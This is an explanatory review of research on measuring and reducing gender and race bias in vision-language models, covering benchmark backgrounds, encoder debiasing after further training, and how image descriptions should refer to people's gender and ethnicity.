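| COCO | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

The object lists probably overstate how much the surroundings reveal, because they can include clothes. The paper's example lists a skirt next to a tennis racket. The background column is a better guide, and its values are well below those in the object column on every benchmark.

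### Small changes to the test pictures

The researchers then altered the test pictures and measured bias again. They shifted the hue or brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, or blurred everything except the person. People who looked at 200 strongly altered pictures from each benchmark still named the original gender at least 99.5% of the time.

Six generative models answered 81 questions such as "Is the person in this image selfish?" with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Their bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. For five CLIP-style models, the score was MaxSkew in the top 1,000 results for 182 phrases about character and occupations. The shift is the relative change in the score:

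shift = 100 × |new score − original score| ÷ |original score|

The table covers only the mildest version of each change. The medians come from the paper's results for each model and benchmark, excluding five cases in which a generative model's original score was too close to zero.

| Mildest change | Generative, median | Generative, largest | CLIP-style, median | CLIP-style, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
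| Hue | 3% | 23% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Brightness | 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 10% of objects blacked out | 19% | 49% | 13% | 22% |
| Background blurred | 20% | 175% | 13% | 43% |

The paper's headline score changes, 175% for generative models and 43% for CLIP-style ones, come from light blurring. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed scores by at most 49%. Features that reveal more about gender tended to cause larger changes, but the correlation was modest for generative models (0.31) and somewhat higher for CLIP-style ones (0.54).

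Object masking also changed the model rankings. Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of five generative models on FACET to the second most biased. But its original score of 0.65 points was close to those of two other models, at 0.68 and 0.72, so its original first place meant little.

### How large the shifts are in practice

The 175% increase is for mPLUG-Owl3 on COCO. The model originally answered "yes" 0.92 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 2.53 points more often after blurring. The increase looks much smaller when expressed as 1.6 points. But the small starting figure may hide larger biases, because the score averages signed differences across questions. If a model answers "yes" 10 points more often for men when asked about mechanics and 10 points more often for women when asked about nurses, the two differences cancel out.

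The 43% is the shift for CLIP's ViT-B/32 version on PHASE, where average MaxSkew rose from 0.180 to 0.250. The more common gender's share of the results would go from about 60% to 64%. (These averages imply a rise of 38%, so the published figure presumably averages shifts that the researchers calculated separately for each sample of pictures.)

The direction of the shifts is more informative than their size. In all 20 combinations of CLIP-style model and benchmark, light blurring raised MaxSkew and masking a tenth of the objects lowered it, a pattern unlikely to be due to chance. Blurring leaves only the person sharp, so the higher scores suggest that ordinary backgrounds had been hiding some of the model's response to the person. Backgrounds can therefore make a benchmark understate bias as well as overstate it.

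The effect of masking is harder to interpret because a black patch over a stethoscope or a mixing bowl may remove a source of bias, but it also removes real evidence that someone is a doctor or a cook. Making a search less accurate can lower MaxSkew by itself. A control with black patches of the same size that cover no object would help separate these effects.

These results are a reason to distrust small debiasing gains. On FACET, light blurring typically changed MaxSkew by 10% and masking by 18%, while Joint V-L's correction had lowered it by 5%. The 5% reduction could still be real, because the corrected and uncorrected models were tested on the same images. It would not be if it appeared with some backgrounds and disappeared with others, but the researchers didn't check this because they tested only models without debiasing.

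### Sensitivity figures beside bias scores

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* argues that nobody can build a benchmark free of such features. Many of them have no labels, so a developer can't balance them, and image generators add biases of their own. The paper instead proposes that researchers publish two numbers, the bias score and the average shift under controlled changes to the pictures. It also suggests a way to combine them:

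combined score = bias × (1 + α × shift)

The constant α sets how much stability counts in the combined score. For example, the paper prefers a model with a bias of 0.05 and a shift of 10% to one with a bias of 0.03 and a shift of 50%, and calls the first "more reliably unbiased". But a 10% shift moves the first model's bias between 0.045 and 0.055, and a 50% shift moves the second's between 0.015 and 0.045, so the second is never more biased. With α = 1, the combined scores are 0.055 and 0.045, and the second model's lower score is still better. The first model does better only if α is above 2, and the paper doesn't say what α should be.

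Publishing the sensitivity figures is still a good idea, but they would be more useful with their positive or negative signs. The proposed formula treats a model whose bias rises when the background is blurred the same as one whose bias falls, even though the two models have different problems.

### Tests that don't need the picture

In multiple-choice tests, the wording of the answers can affect a model's choice more than the image does. In *debiaSAE*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked for this by running bias tests with and without the images. They report five models and six datasets in the abstract, but list eight model versions and five existing datasets in the methods, one of which they also adapted. They concluded that portrait collections such as UTKFace and CelebA were informative, but that two scene-based tests, PATA and VLStereoSet, were not.

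The table shows results for one of their models, LLaVA Mistral 7B. The first four rows give F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect. The last row gives the share of answers that were stereotyped, which would be about 33% if the model chose at random.

| Test | Without pictures | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, naming the gender | 34.2 | 97.1 |
| UTKFace, naming the race | 2.8 | 71.9 |
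| PATA, captions about age | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| PATA, captions about gender | 98.4 | 92.9 |
| VLStereoSet, gender | 74.6% | 59.2% |

One item in *VLStereoSet* (Zhou, Lai and Jiang, 2022) pairs a picture with three captions: "My sister is caring", "My sister is rude" and the meaningless "My sister is hi". If the picture shows a rude sister, a model that picks "caring" counts as biased. But the word "sister" already specifies the gender, and a model may rate "caring" as more likely from the text alone. It would then get a high bias score whether or not it stereotypes the women in the pictures.

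The text in VLStereoSet leads models to the stereotyped answer, so it is wrong to describe the benchmark as "solvable from the text." This is still a bias, but it comes from language rather than vision. Zhou and colleagues anticipated the problem and tried to separate the two sources by replacing "sister" with "sibling" and the picture with a blank. They found both language and visual gender bias in the two models they examined this way.

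PATA can be solved from the text alone. Its captions are either favourable, such as "photo of a law-abiding citizen", or offensive, and the favourable one is apparently always correct, so a model can get full marks by always choosing it. Sasse and colleagues therefore reject PATA, but their results also allow the opposite conclusion. LLaVA Mistral treated the age groups identically without pictures, with a parity ratio of 1.00, but the ratio fell to 0.85 when pictures were included. A test of visual bias should detect a difference that appears only when the model is shown the people. The fault also doesn't affect image search, where all the pictures are ranked against the same phrase, so PATA's MaxSkew scores remain usable.

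Text can also override a clear picture. Sasse and colleagues adapted VisoGender, a test of pronouns for people at work, by misstating who was in the picture, for example calling a male doctor with a female patient "a woman helping a man". On pictures of two people, the accuracy of LLaVA's largest version fell from 87.8% to 57.1%. Some of that drop may reflect deference to the user rather than gender bias. The researchers also raised the accuracy of two PaliGemma models by 3 to 16 points by adjusting their internal features. But they chose the best setting for each dataset using the same questions they reported results on, so part of the gain may be luck that wouldn't carry over to new data.

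General benchmarks have the same weakness. *MMGist* (2026) measured text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. It attributes these scores to wording that gives away the answer and facts that language models already know. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a text-only model on the test questions themselves to find the exploitable ones. Applying this method to VSI-Bench lowered a model's score without images from 44.7 to 32.0, but its score with images also fell, from 57.1 to 48.7. Such audits also need a chance baseline. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models were exactly as accurate without the image on 20.2% of the questions in one benchmark, but chance alone would produce this result on 17.0%.

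### Holding the scene fixed

Counterfactual images remove the difference in surroundings. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's guesses about their edited photographs with its guesses about the ordinary photographs in VisBias. They scored how far the guesses for each group departed from the guesses for everyone, with 0 meaning no difference. For salary, the score was 7.5 for women and 11.7 for men on the ordinary photographs, but 4.2 and 4.7 on the edited ones. For education, it was 4.0 for women and 7.0 for men on the ordinary photographs, and 0.8 for both on the edited ones.

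Much of the apparent gender bias in the ordinary photographs therefore probably came from something other than the face, although the two sets also show different people. The results for race are less consistent, since differences in guessed salary shrank for all five groups but differences in guessed education grew for three.

Cropping the edited photographs more tightly changed some individual answers and the size of some racial gaps, but not the direction or overall pattern of the gaps. This roughly fits the view that backgrounds distort comparisons mainly when they differ between groups, since the backgrounds in these photographs were the same across groups.

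Editing images introduces new faults, such as faces that don't match the bodies. The gender gap in guessed salaries was 15% when face and body didn't match and 11% when they did, so the mismatch explains only part of the gap.

### Measurement error or part of the bias?

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* treats a model's response to surroundings as a distortion of "actual gender bias". That makes sense for testing whether the model treats a man and a woman differently in the same scene, but less sense for testing how it treats women in the photographs people really take. When a captioner calls a woman "a man" because of her snowboard, the error comes entirely from an object, but it affects women and is the standard example of gender bias in captioning. Subtracting such errors as noise would remove what researchers set out to measure.

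A better criterion is whether the surroundings are evidence for the answer. A stethoscope is good evidence that someone is a doctor, so a model should respond to it even if more men than women in the test set wear one. But no background is evidence that a person is selfish. If a model is more likely to label people selfish when they are in kitchens, and more women than men appear in kitchens, the labels harm women more, whether or not gender itself affected the output.

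Low sensitivity isn't always desirable. Seth and colleagues created PATA because they had the opposite complaint about backgrounds, that images showed too little of them. They argued that a cropped face gives a model no basis for judging a caption, so any match is "incidental at best". Their heat maps for "doctor" show the original CLIP relying on the face and hair, and the debiased version relying on the stethoscope. Masking objects would probably change the debiased model's answers more, which would worsen its sensitivity score even though relying on the stethoscope is an improvement.

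Clothing is harder to classify, because it belongs to the person but is also a choice. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces, changed one visible feature at a time, and asked six open models for judgements such as "wealthy" or "poor". Clothing style caused the largest shifts of any feature, especially in judgements of wealth and style. Differences between genders and ethnic groups were smaller than those between ages and body types. Framing may account for part of the clothing effect, because the original portraits showed only head and shoulders while the clothing versions showed the whole body. Still, a model that rates people lower for worn-out clothes could disadvantage a poorer ethnic group without responding to ethnicity, and a test that held clothing fixed would miss this.

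### Changing only the test pictures

Backgrounds can't explain every lost gain. With one version of CLIP, RG-TTA lost most of its age gain even on FairFace's cropped faces, which show hardly any background. Backgrounds are a more plausible explanation for FACET, where a fairly modest experiment could test it.

A developer would measure recognition gaps on FACET for CLIP and for a version with a gender correction built on faces. They would then test the same two models on a subset of FACET pictures in which, within each occupation, each kind of object and setting appears equally often with women and men. The gain should reappear on these matched pictures if the surroundings had hidden it, but not if the correction had learned too little from cropped faces. Blurring the backgrounds would then test the theory of leftover cues, which predicts that the corrected model has become more sensitive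 to backgrounds than the original. If only the benchmark is at fault, the two models should be about equally sensitive.

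## The view that later training overrides a debiased encoder

Developers build a captioner or chat model by combining an image encoder with a language model and training the result further. On this view, the language model and the further training determine the bias that users encounter, so correcting the encoder changes little. This explanation applies only to generative vision-language models. Image search compares embeddings directly, with no further training, so later training can't explain why CLIP-style models lost their debiasing gains on FACET.

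### How training could undo a correction

Developers often freeze the weights of the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, the small network that links them. They train it on pictures with captions and answers, many of which mention a man or a woman. Anything that helps the model predict those words lowers its training loss.

Suppose an encoder represents gender along one direction, with +0.6 for men and −0.6 for women, and a debiasing method shrinks these values to +0.24 and −0.24. The connector can learn to multiply that direction by 2.5, which restores the original difference. If the method sets the values to 0, the connector can't recover gender from that direction, but it can learn to rely more on hair, clothing or background. In both cases, the encoder would pass a fairness test on its own, but the finished model might behave as it would have without debiasing.

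### Ten encoders and one language model

Ramos and colleagues published the most direct test of this view in August 2025. From 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar accuracy (60% to 65%) but different amounts of bias. They joined each one to the language model Phi-3, froze both, and trained a two-layer connector between them, first on captions and then on questions and instructions. They used the same training data and settings for all ten.

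They measured the encoders' bias by MaxSkew on FairFace and by how evenly the encoders retrieved the right captions for different groups. For the finished models, they compared answer accuracy and caption quality between groups, and measured bias amplification in the answers and LIC in the captions. Pairing these measures for different protected attributes gave 28 rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if ranking the encoders by bias gives the same order as ranking the finished models built on them, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

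The strongest of the 28 correlations was 0.61, between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the finished model. Its p-value was 0.06, meaning chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time. Most of the others were weak. The direction of a performance gap did not reliably carry over from encoder to finished model either. A chat model could answer questions better for darker-skinned people even though its encoder retrieved captions better for lighter-skinned people. Ramos and colleagues concluded that bias in the encoder is "largely irrelevant" to bias in the finished model.

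### What ten models can show

With only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it roughly 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 30 models, or nearly all the encoders that Ramos and colleagues started with. The 95% confidence interval around their strongest result runs from about −0.05 to 0.90, so the result is compatible with either no correlation or a very strong one.

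The 28 tests are more informative together than separately. If the true correlation were 0.5 in every test, about eight should have been significant, and none was. But all 28 used the same ten models, so an unlucky selection could have weakened the correlations in many tests at once. The study is fairly good evidence against a strong link across all measures, but poor evidence against a moderate link on some of them.

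The correlation could also be low even if later training had no effect, because an encoder's bias varies with the kind of picture. One of the 29 encoders, for instance, had low gender bias on PHASE as a whole but the highest on guitar pictures. Ramos and colleagues compared gender bias on the whole dataset with gender bias on individual clusters of pictures. Across all 29 encoders, the correlation was 0.59 for pictures with watermarks, 0.29 for music, 0.16 for people walking, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. Nobody had trained these encoders further. If an encoder's overall score barely predicts its own bias on sports pictures, we shouldn't expect it to predict a chat model's bias on a different collection. Some of the 28 tests avoided part of this problem by using COCO images for both the encoder and the finished model.

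Correlations also detect only differences between encoders. If all ten encoders associated nurses with women equally strongly, and all ten chat models inherited the association in full, the study would find no correlation. This could have happened, because the ten came from one suite of models that differ in architecture and amount of training. Ramos and colleagues also did not debias any of the encoders, and debiasing might change an encoder far more than these ten differ from one another.

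### Do the models really converge?

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the frozen language model explains the weak correlations. Every connector has to produce vectors that Phi-3 can use, so different encoders should give it similar input. To check this, they calculated the similarity between every pair of PHASE images within each model, then used the cosine to compare the lists of similarities from different models. The average cosine rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 after the connectors were trained, while the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

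These figures are less striking than they look, because the cosine between two lists of positive numbers is high to begin with. Suppose the image similarities average 0.5 in each of two models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the models don't agree at all on which images are most alike. The cosine is still:

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.96

With an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.07, it would be 0.994. So the rise could just mean that the connectors make all pictures look more alike. A correlation would be a better test because it subtracts the averages first and would be 0 in both cases.

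Research on objects that models describe but that aren't in the picture gives another reason for doubt. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that chat models push image vectors towards the region occupied by text. Much of the overlap lies along a few directions that carry no information about the particular picture. Removing those directions helped a simple classifier recognise a picture's objects more accurately from the remaining vectors. It also reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object from 52.8% to 45.6%.

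This supports part of the view, since language patterns can evidently outweigh visual evidence. But the visual detail was still there, and an encoder's bias could survive in the same way while the models look nearly identical overall. The convergence result may therefore show only that this recipe, with this language model, makes encoder bias hard to see, not that the bias is irrelevant.

Training the encoder as well might not change much. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) compared versions of LLaVA-NeXT with a frozen and a trainable encoder and found that their over-reliance on text developed in almost the same way. It found less over-reliance in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA-1.5 and suggested that a stronger encoder was the reason, but the two models differ in many other ways.

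### Earlier studies of retraining

The idea was first tested on language models. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) debiased a model while training it on one task, then trained it on a second task without debiasing. Later papers cite it as evidence that the benefit can carry over.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found little benefit from debiasing RoBERTa, a language model, before training it to identify people's occupations from online biographies. They used projection to debias its word embeddings, which reduced its association of occupations with "he" or "she". After training, however, the model still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he". A version of RoBERTa with no pretraining ended up with nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation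 of 0.93).

The training biographies explained most of that pattern. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in the recognition rate for women relative to men. Yet rebalancing the biographies barely changed the pretrained model's bias. Steed and colleagues point out that rebalancing changes how often women appear in each occupation but not how the biographies describe them. Their results support the claim that later data matter more than a debiased starting point, but offer no easy way to fix the later data.

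For image classifiers, the effect of a biased starting model depended on the amount of later training. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) deliberately built a biased model by training it to tell men from women. They then trained it on 1,024 CelebA faces to recognise 11 traits, one at a time, and compared it with models first trained on less gendered tasks. The biased model had a larger gender gap in false alarms for four traits: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The difference disappeared with more training images, after about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

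A modest change to the training images also helped. In the images used to teach a model to detect bags under the eyes, women made up 20% of the people who had them. When Wang and Russakovsky raised that share to 30%, the gap in false alarm rates between women and men fell from 46 to 27 percentage points with no loss of accuracy.

Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer of the network, so training on the new data could overwrite the old weights. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) had reported that biases tend to persist even when the new data don't contain them. Wang and Russakovsky think the biases persisted because that study froze some layers. If they are right, their result does not extend to chat models with frozen encoders, including the ten that Ramos and colleagues built, because training those models can change only how the rest of the system uses the encoder's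 output.

The earliest of these studies to cover vision-language models, *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023), found mixed evidence for this view. In the three model families it examined (LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP), bias amplification before task training did not predict bias amplification afterwards. But the researchers also gave the models an extra round of pretraining in which neutral words such as "person" gradually replaced "man" and "woman" in the captions. After ordinary task training, most of these models had smaller performance gaps than the originals on VQA 2.0 and in image search.

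An intervention before task training can therefore improve the finished model on one measure and not on another. The gaps here were between questions or captions with male, female and neutral words, so they are not only gaps between women and men. Most results came from a single training run. Cabello and colleagues attribute LXMERT's higher accuracy mainly to the additional training rather than the neutral captions, and the additional training might also explain the smaller gaps.

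### Encoders used without further training

When a developer uses an encoder as it is, its bias reaches the results. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of CLIP and BLIP-2 on image and text retrieval in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. In one experiment, they measured whether each face's embedding was closer to 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 best-matching words for the same face and averaged how positive those words were. Across 114 analyses of this kind, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.83.

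This doesn't contradict the correlations from Ramos and colleagues, because they compared models with one another, while Ghate and colleagues compared individual images or texts within one model. Both of their measures also depend on the same embeddings, so a face that lies close to negative words will naturally retrieve more of them. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not automatic, since it varied between groups. In one BLIP-2 test, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men.

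Of the 114 analyses, 42 were baseline checks, such as whether positive pictures retrieved positive words. The other 72 concerned bias, and their correlations averaged about 0.82. The researchers calculated the correlations separately for each group, so a high value shows that faces with more negative associations retrieve more negative words than other faces of the same group, but not how much of the difference between groups reaches the results.

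*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in text-only models. When a model was adapted to a task with prompts rather than further training, its gender bias before and after adaptation was highly correlated. The link between the original model's bias and bias in the final output seems to weaken mainly when developers retrain the model, so a company that uses CLIP directly for image search has good reason to correct the encoder.

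### Which component carries the bias

A chat model's bias depends on whether the user describes a person in words or supplies a picture, so the language model doesn't determine that bias by itself. In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) converted a text benchmark of social bias into generated pictures and found that models' fairness scores fell by an average of 0.291, though the size of the drop depended on the model family. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) found negligible bias in GPT-4o's judgements of people described in text and much more when it received images, particularly on race, health and social class.

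Later training, rather than the encoder, may still be responsible for the difference. *Edu-MMBias* suggests that its result arose because developers trained these models to avoid stereotypes in text but not in pictures.

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) tried to locate gender bias by debiasing one side of a model at a time. They trained either the image side or the text side on celebrity faces that contradict stereotypes and froze the other. They tested how accurately the model identified the gender of people at work, in pictures of one or two people. The table gives the accuracy gap between women and men in percentage points, with overall accuracy in brackets.

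| Model and pictures | Original | Text side trained | Image side trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one person | 6 (94%) | 5 (94%) | 0 (97%) |
| CLIP, two people | 30 (56%) | 17 (57%) | 8 (58%) |
| PaliGemma 2, one person | 33 (63%) | 1 (99%) | 3 (40%) |
| PaliGemma 2, two people | 45 (68%) | 7 (75%) | 18 (56%) |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the bias is mainly in the image encoder in CLIP but in the text side in PaliGemma 2, as the view predicts for generative models. However, training PaliGemma 2's text side raised its accuracy on pictures of one person from 63% to 99%, and a model that is almost always right can't have a large gap. The training may simply have taught it the task. The text side also has about five times as many parameters as the image side, so there was more to adjust. Training the image side nearly closed the gap too, but only by making the model worse than random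 guessing.

In September 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues published a more detailed search in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*. They asked chat models whether a photo showed, say, a male nurse, then repeated the question with the gender reversed. While a model processed the reversed question, they partly replaced one layer's activations with those from the original question and measured how far the answer moved back toward the original. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, replacing activations in the last language layer accounted for 65% of the difference between the two answers on FACET. Layers in the image encoder accounted for about 35%.

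Those percentages are weak evidence of where visual bias comes from, because the researchers changed the gender in the question, not the picture. LLaVA's image encoder never receives the question, so its activations should be identical in both cases, and replacing them should have no effect. The 35% is therefore hard to explain. In InstructBLIP, the image layers accounted for almost nothing, as expected, but they became the most important layers when the question didn't mention an occupation.

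Zhao and colleagues also weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5, one at a time, to test whether the sensitive layers were good places to intervene. The correlation between a layer's sensitivity and the resulting fall in bias was only 0.33. Weakening a middle language layer, the second most sensitive of the six, hardly changed the bias score. Weakening the image layers lowered the score a lot, but perhaps only because the model could no longer process images well and answered "no" more often.

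### Correcting the encoder before or after training

If later training overrides a debiased encoder, a correction made before the connector is trained should lose more of its effect the longer that training lasts. The same correction made to a finished model should keep its effect, because no later training lets the model adapt to it. The other three explanations give little reason to expect this difference.

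Some evidence supports the second half of the prediction. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* edited the encoder's output in InternVL2, a finished chat model, and left the rest unchanged. It reports that the model's "yes" answers differed significantly between pictures of women and men 40% to 50% less often. Bias that passes through the encoder can therefore reach users, at least in this model. It is less clear that removing gender information caused the improvement, because switching off random neurons in CLIP had reduced gender skew almost as much as switching off the gender neurons.

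A full test would use one encoder and one correction. The developer would train several chat models on the corrected encoder and several on the original, using different random seeds, and then apply the correction to half of the models built on the original. The test pictures would all resemble the source dataset, so that a change in the kind of image couldn't explain a loss of the debiasing gain. Repeating the experiment with a second language model would test this view's other prediction, that changing the language model alters the bias more than changing the encoder does. Ramos and colleagues could not check this because all ten of their chat models used Phi-3.

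## What a fair description of a person would be

Whether a debiasing method has made a model fairer depends on what the model should have said. In interviews for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a blind user of Be My AI, an app that describes photos, said the app had called a short-haired woman "a person" without specifying her gender. The user considered this a failure. Hendricks and colleagues would have counted the same caption as correct, because they did not treat neutral words as errors.

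A model could leave out gender and ethnicity, state them when they are visible, decline to infer them, or use only what people say about themselves.

### Leaving gender and ethnicity out

A captioner that never writes "man" or "woman" can't pick the wrong word, and it treats non-binary people like everyone else. Several companies have adopted this approach at least in part. According to Microsoft's *Image captions (version 4.0)*, the company's captioner uses gender words by default, but customers can have it write "person" instead. Microsoft's *Overview* of automatic image descriptions recommends this captioner because neutral captions avoid some embarrassing errors, such as labelling a man "woman".

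*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes two stricter policies. In 2020, Google stopped returning "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service, reasoning that nobody can infer gender from appearance. Facebook left gender out of the photo descriptions it generates for screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people. It dropped 103 of the 200 most common concepts in users' photos, including every gender word, but kept "beard" and "jewelry", from which a listener may guess the gender anyway.

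Replacing gendered words in a finished caption is not enough to make it fair. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a Microsoft customer posting as mm found that the neutral option left pronouns in place, as in "a person with her eyes closed". Changing "man" to "person" also leaves in any details the model added because of the gender word, such as a suit and tie that aren't in the image.

Bhargava therefore removed gender words from the training captions so that they could not influence the rest of the sentence. A separate classifier then predicted gender from only the part of the picture showing the person, and a program put "man" or "woman" back into the caption. The captions were about as good as an ordinary captioner's on COCO's usual pictures, and better on pictures that went against the usual pairings of gender and activity. A developer who wants gender-neutral captions can skip the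 classifier. The captioner's input still includes the person, though, so its captions could focus on women's clothes and men's actions without using any gender words.

Neutral descriptions leave out details that some users want. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) reports interviews with 21 blind and low-vision people, one of whom said that descriptions are less helpful when they omit skin tone or gender. Sighted people get this information at a glance, so only people who can't see the picture lose it when a caption is neutral.

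### Stating what is visible

The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York takes the opposite view in its guidelines for describing images, which Hanley and colleagues quote. The museum holds that anything a sighted visitor can see should be described to visitors who can't see it.

People have practical reasons to want this. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users, all of them non-white, non-binary or transgender. Nineteen said that other people's appearance mattered to them when a conversation was about identity. One Black deafblind man had disagreed online with an activist without knowing she was a woman, and she told him he was talking to her the way men typically talk to women.

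Some pictures don't clearly show a person's gender. Bhargava found a COCO picture of a snowboarder whom two annotators called a woman and two called a man. Even a clear picture shows only how someone looks. Microsoft's Seeing AI app described one of Bennett's participants, who is neither a man nor a woman, sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. That participant found it partly funny, but others did not. Thirteen of the 25 participants said that other people's mistakes about their race or gender had harmed them significantly, including nine of the 11 who were non-binary or transgender.

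Developers can set a model to name a trait only when its confidence score is high enough. Facebook required about 80% confidence for ordinary labels and up to 98% for sensitive ones. Hanley and colleagues object that this deals only with technical accuracy. A model can match someone to the men in its training data with 98% confidence, and the person may still not be a man. The confidence score also doesn't show whether gender is worth mentioning in a given picture.

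When the describer doesn't know how a person identifies, 24 of Bennett's 25 participants favoured the compromise of describing appearance, such as skin tone, hairstyle and clothing, instead of using labels such as "woman" or "Asian". Listeners can then draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do, but from far less information. Hanley and colleagues point out that someone who hears only "person" and "red nail polish" may read too much into the nail polish. Two of Bennett's participants thought that the compromise withheld information and that a sighted describer who had assumed someone's gender should say so.

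### Declining to infer

A model can also refuse to answer questions about a person's gender or ethnicity. The best reason to refuse is to protect the people in the picture, who usually haven't agreed to be analyzed. Bennett and colleagues cite the surveillance of Uyghurs as an example of what recognizing these traits automatically makes possible. A more accurate model would make this kind of harm worse.

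In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, OpenAI said it had added refusals for most requests about sensitive traits. It argued that a tool could do harm even if it performed equally well for every group.

Blind users bore much of the burden of OpenAI's early caution. Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI, told its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's model might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions for privacy reasons, and called the result "frustrating and disappointing". Redmond recounts that the facial descriptions later came back, and that the head of Be My Eyes confirmed this without explaining why.

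Rules about identifying people are separate from the question of how to describe them fairly. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude will refuse to name the people in a picture. A model could follow that rule and still describe a stranger as a woman with dark skin.

A model can also use a trait that it doesn't mention. Hirota and colleagues found that models which refused most direct questions about people still gave the characters in their stories different jobs depending on the user's photograph. Refusals limit what a model reveals about a person, but a developer has to test separately whether the person's group affects the model's other answers.

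### Using people's own words

Bennett's participants always wanted to be described in the words they used for themselves. If a describer couldn't ask, participants accepted the gender on the person's social media profile. Of the four rules, only this one deals with identity rather than appearance, so it best protects people who are often misdescribed.

Most pictures, however, come with no such information. Only three participants regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities when they described photos of themselves for people they knew, and they didn't do it every time. Most assumed their friends knew what they looked like. Some worried that expecting everyone to disclose these details would put pressure on minorities, and some had not made their gender public.

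Facial recognition could link a photo to the person's profile, but Hanley and colleagues warn that people might then have to accept facial recognition to avoid being described wrongly. People who write their own descriptions may leave out what screen reader users want to know. Mott, Tang and Cutrell (2023), in *Accessibility of Profile Pictures*, found mismatches between how sighted people would describe profile pictures and what screen reader users wanted from the descriptions.

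Bennett's participants, who belong to the groups most at risk of misdescription, disagreed about whether developers should release AI that describes race, gender and disability. Six wanted it despite the errors, nine wanted developers to deal with the risks first, and ten doubted that it was appropriate at all. A sample of 25 can't show how common these opinions are, and the interviews took place before today's chat models existed.

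### What perceived labels leave out

Most fairness tests use the second rule and treat annotators' impressions as the correct answers. Annotators of the PHASE collection agreed closely on gender, but that doesn't mean the people pictured would agree with them. FairFace has only two gender labels, so a model could misgender every non-binary person and still get a perfect score on it.

Race labels depend on the country where they were made. Brazil's census has a category called "pardo", meaning roughly brown or mixed, which has no direct equivalent in the US census or in FairFace, so FairFace's annotators could label the same Brazilian "Latino-Hispanic", "Black" or "White". According to research that Mohsin and colleagues cite, the main grounds for bias in India, besides gender, are region, religion and caste. FairFace records none of these, and a face may not show them.

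Skin tone doesn't always match racial identity, as one of Bennett's participants said, even though it looks like a more objective choice. The two are also hard to separate in practice. Cooper Hewitt advises describers to mention skin tone and to name an ethnicity only if they know it, yet it allows "black" and "white" where the skin tone is obvious. Some of Bennett's participants feared that "light" and "dark" would encourage colourism, which is prejudice against people with darker skin, often within one ethnic group. In PHASE, annotators agreed on skin tone even less than on ethnicity, perhaps partly because neighbouring steps on a six-step scale are easy to confuse.

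### Equal shares, the pool or the workforce

Image search raises a further question, because its results can be unfair even if every person in them has the right label. Suppose 40% of the people in an image pool are women, and a search for "doctor" also returns 40% women. A debiasing method then raises their share of the results to 50%. With equal shares as the target, MaxSkew is now 0. With the pool's shares as the target, it is the larger of these two values:

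women: ln(0.50 ÷ 0.40) = 0.223

men: ln(0.50 ÷ 0.60) = −0.182

A third option is the share of women among a country's doctors. The table includes two imaginary countries.

| Target share of women | MaxSkew before (40% women) | MaxSkew after (50% women) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares: 50% | 0.182 | 0 |
| Image pool: 40% | 0 | 0.223 |
| Workforce of country A: 25% | 0.470 | 0.693 |
| Workforce of country B: 75% | 0.875 | 0.693 |

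The method removes all the bias under the first target but creates bias under the second. The new results get the same score in both countries, although they contain too many women for country A and too many men for country B.

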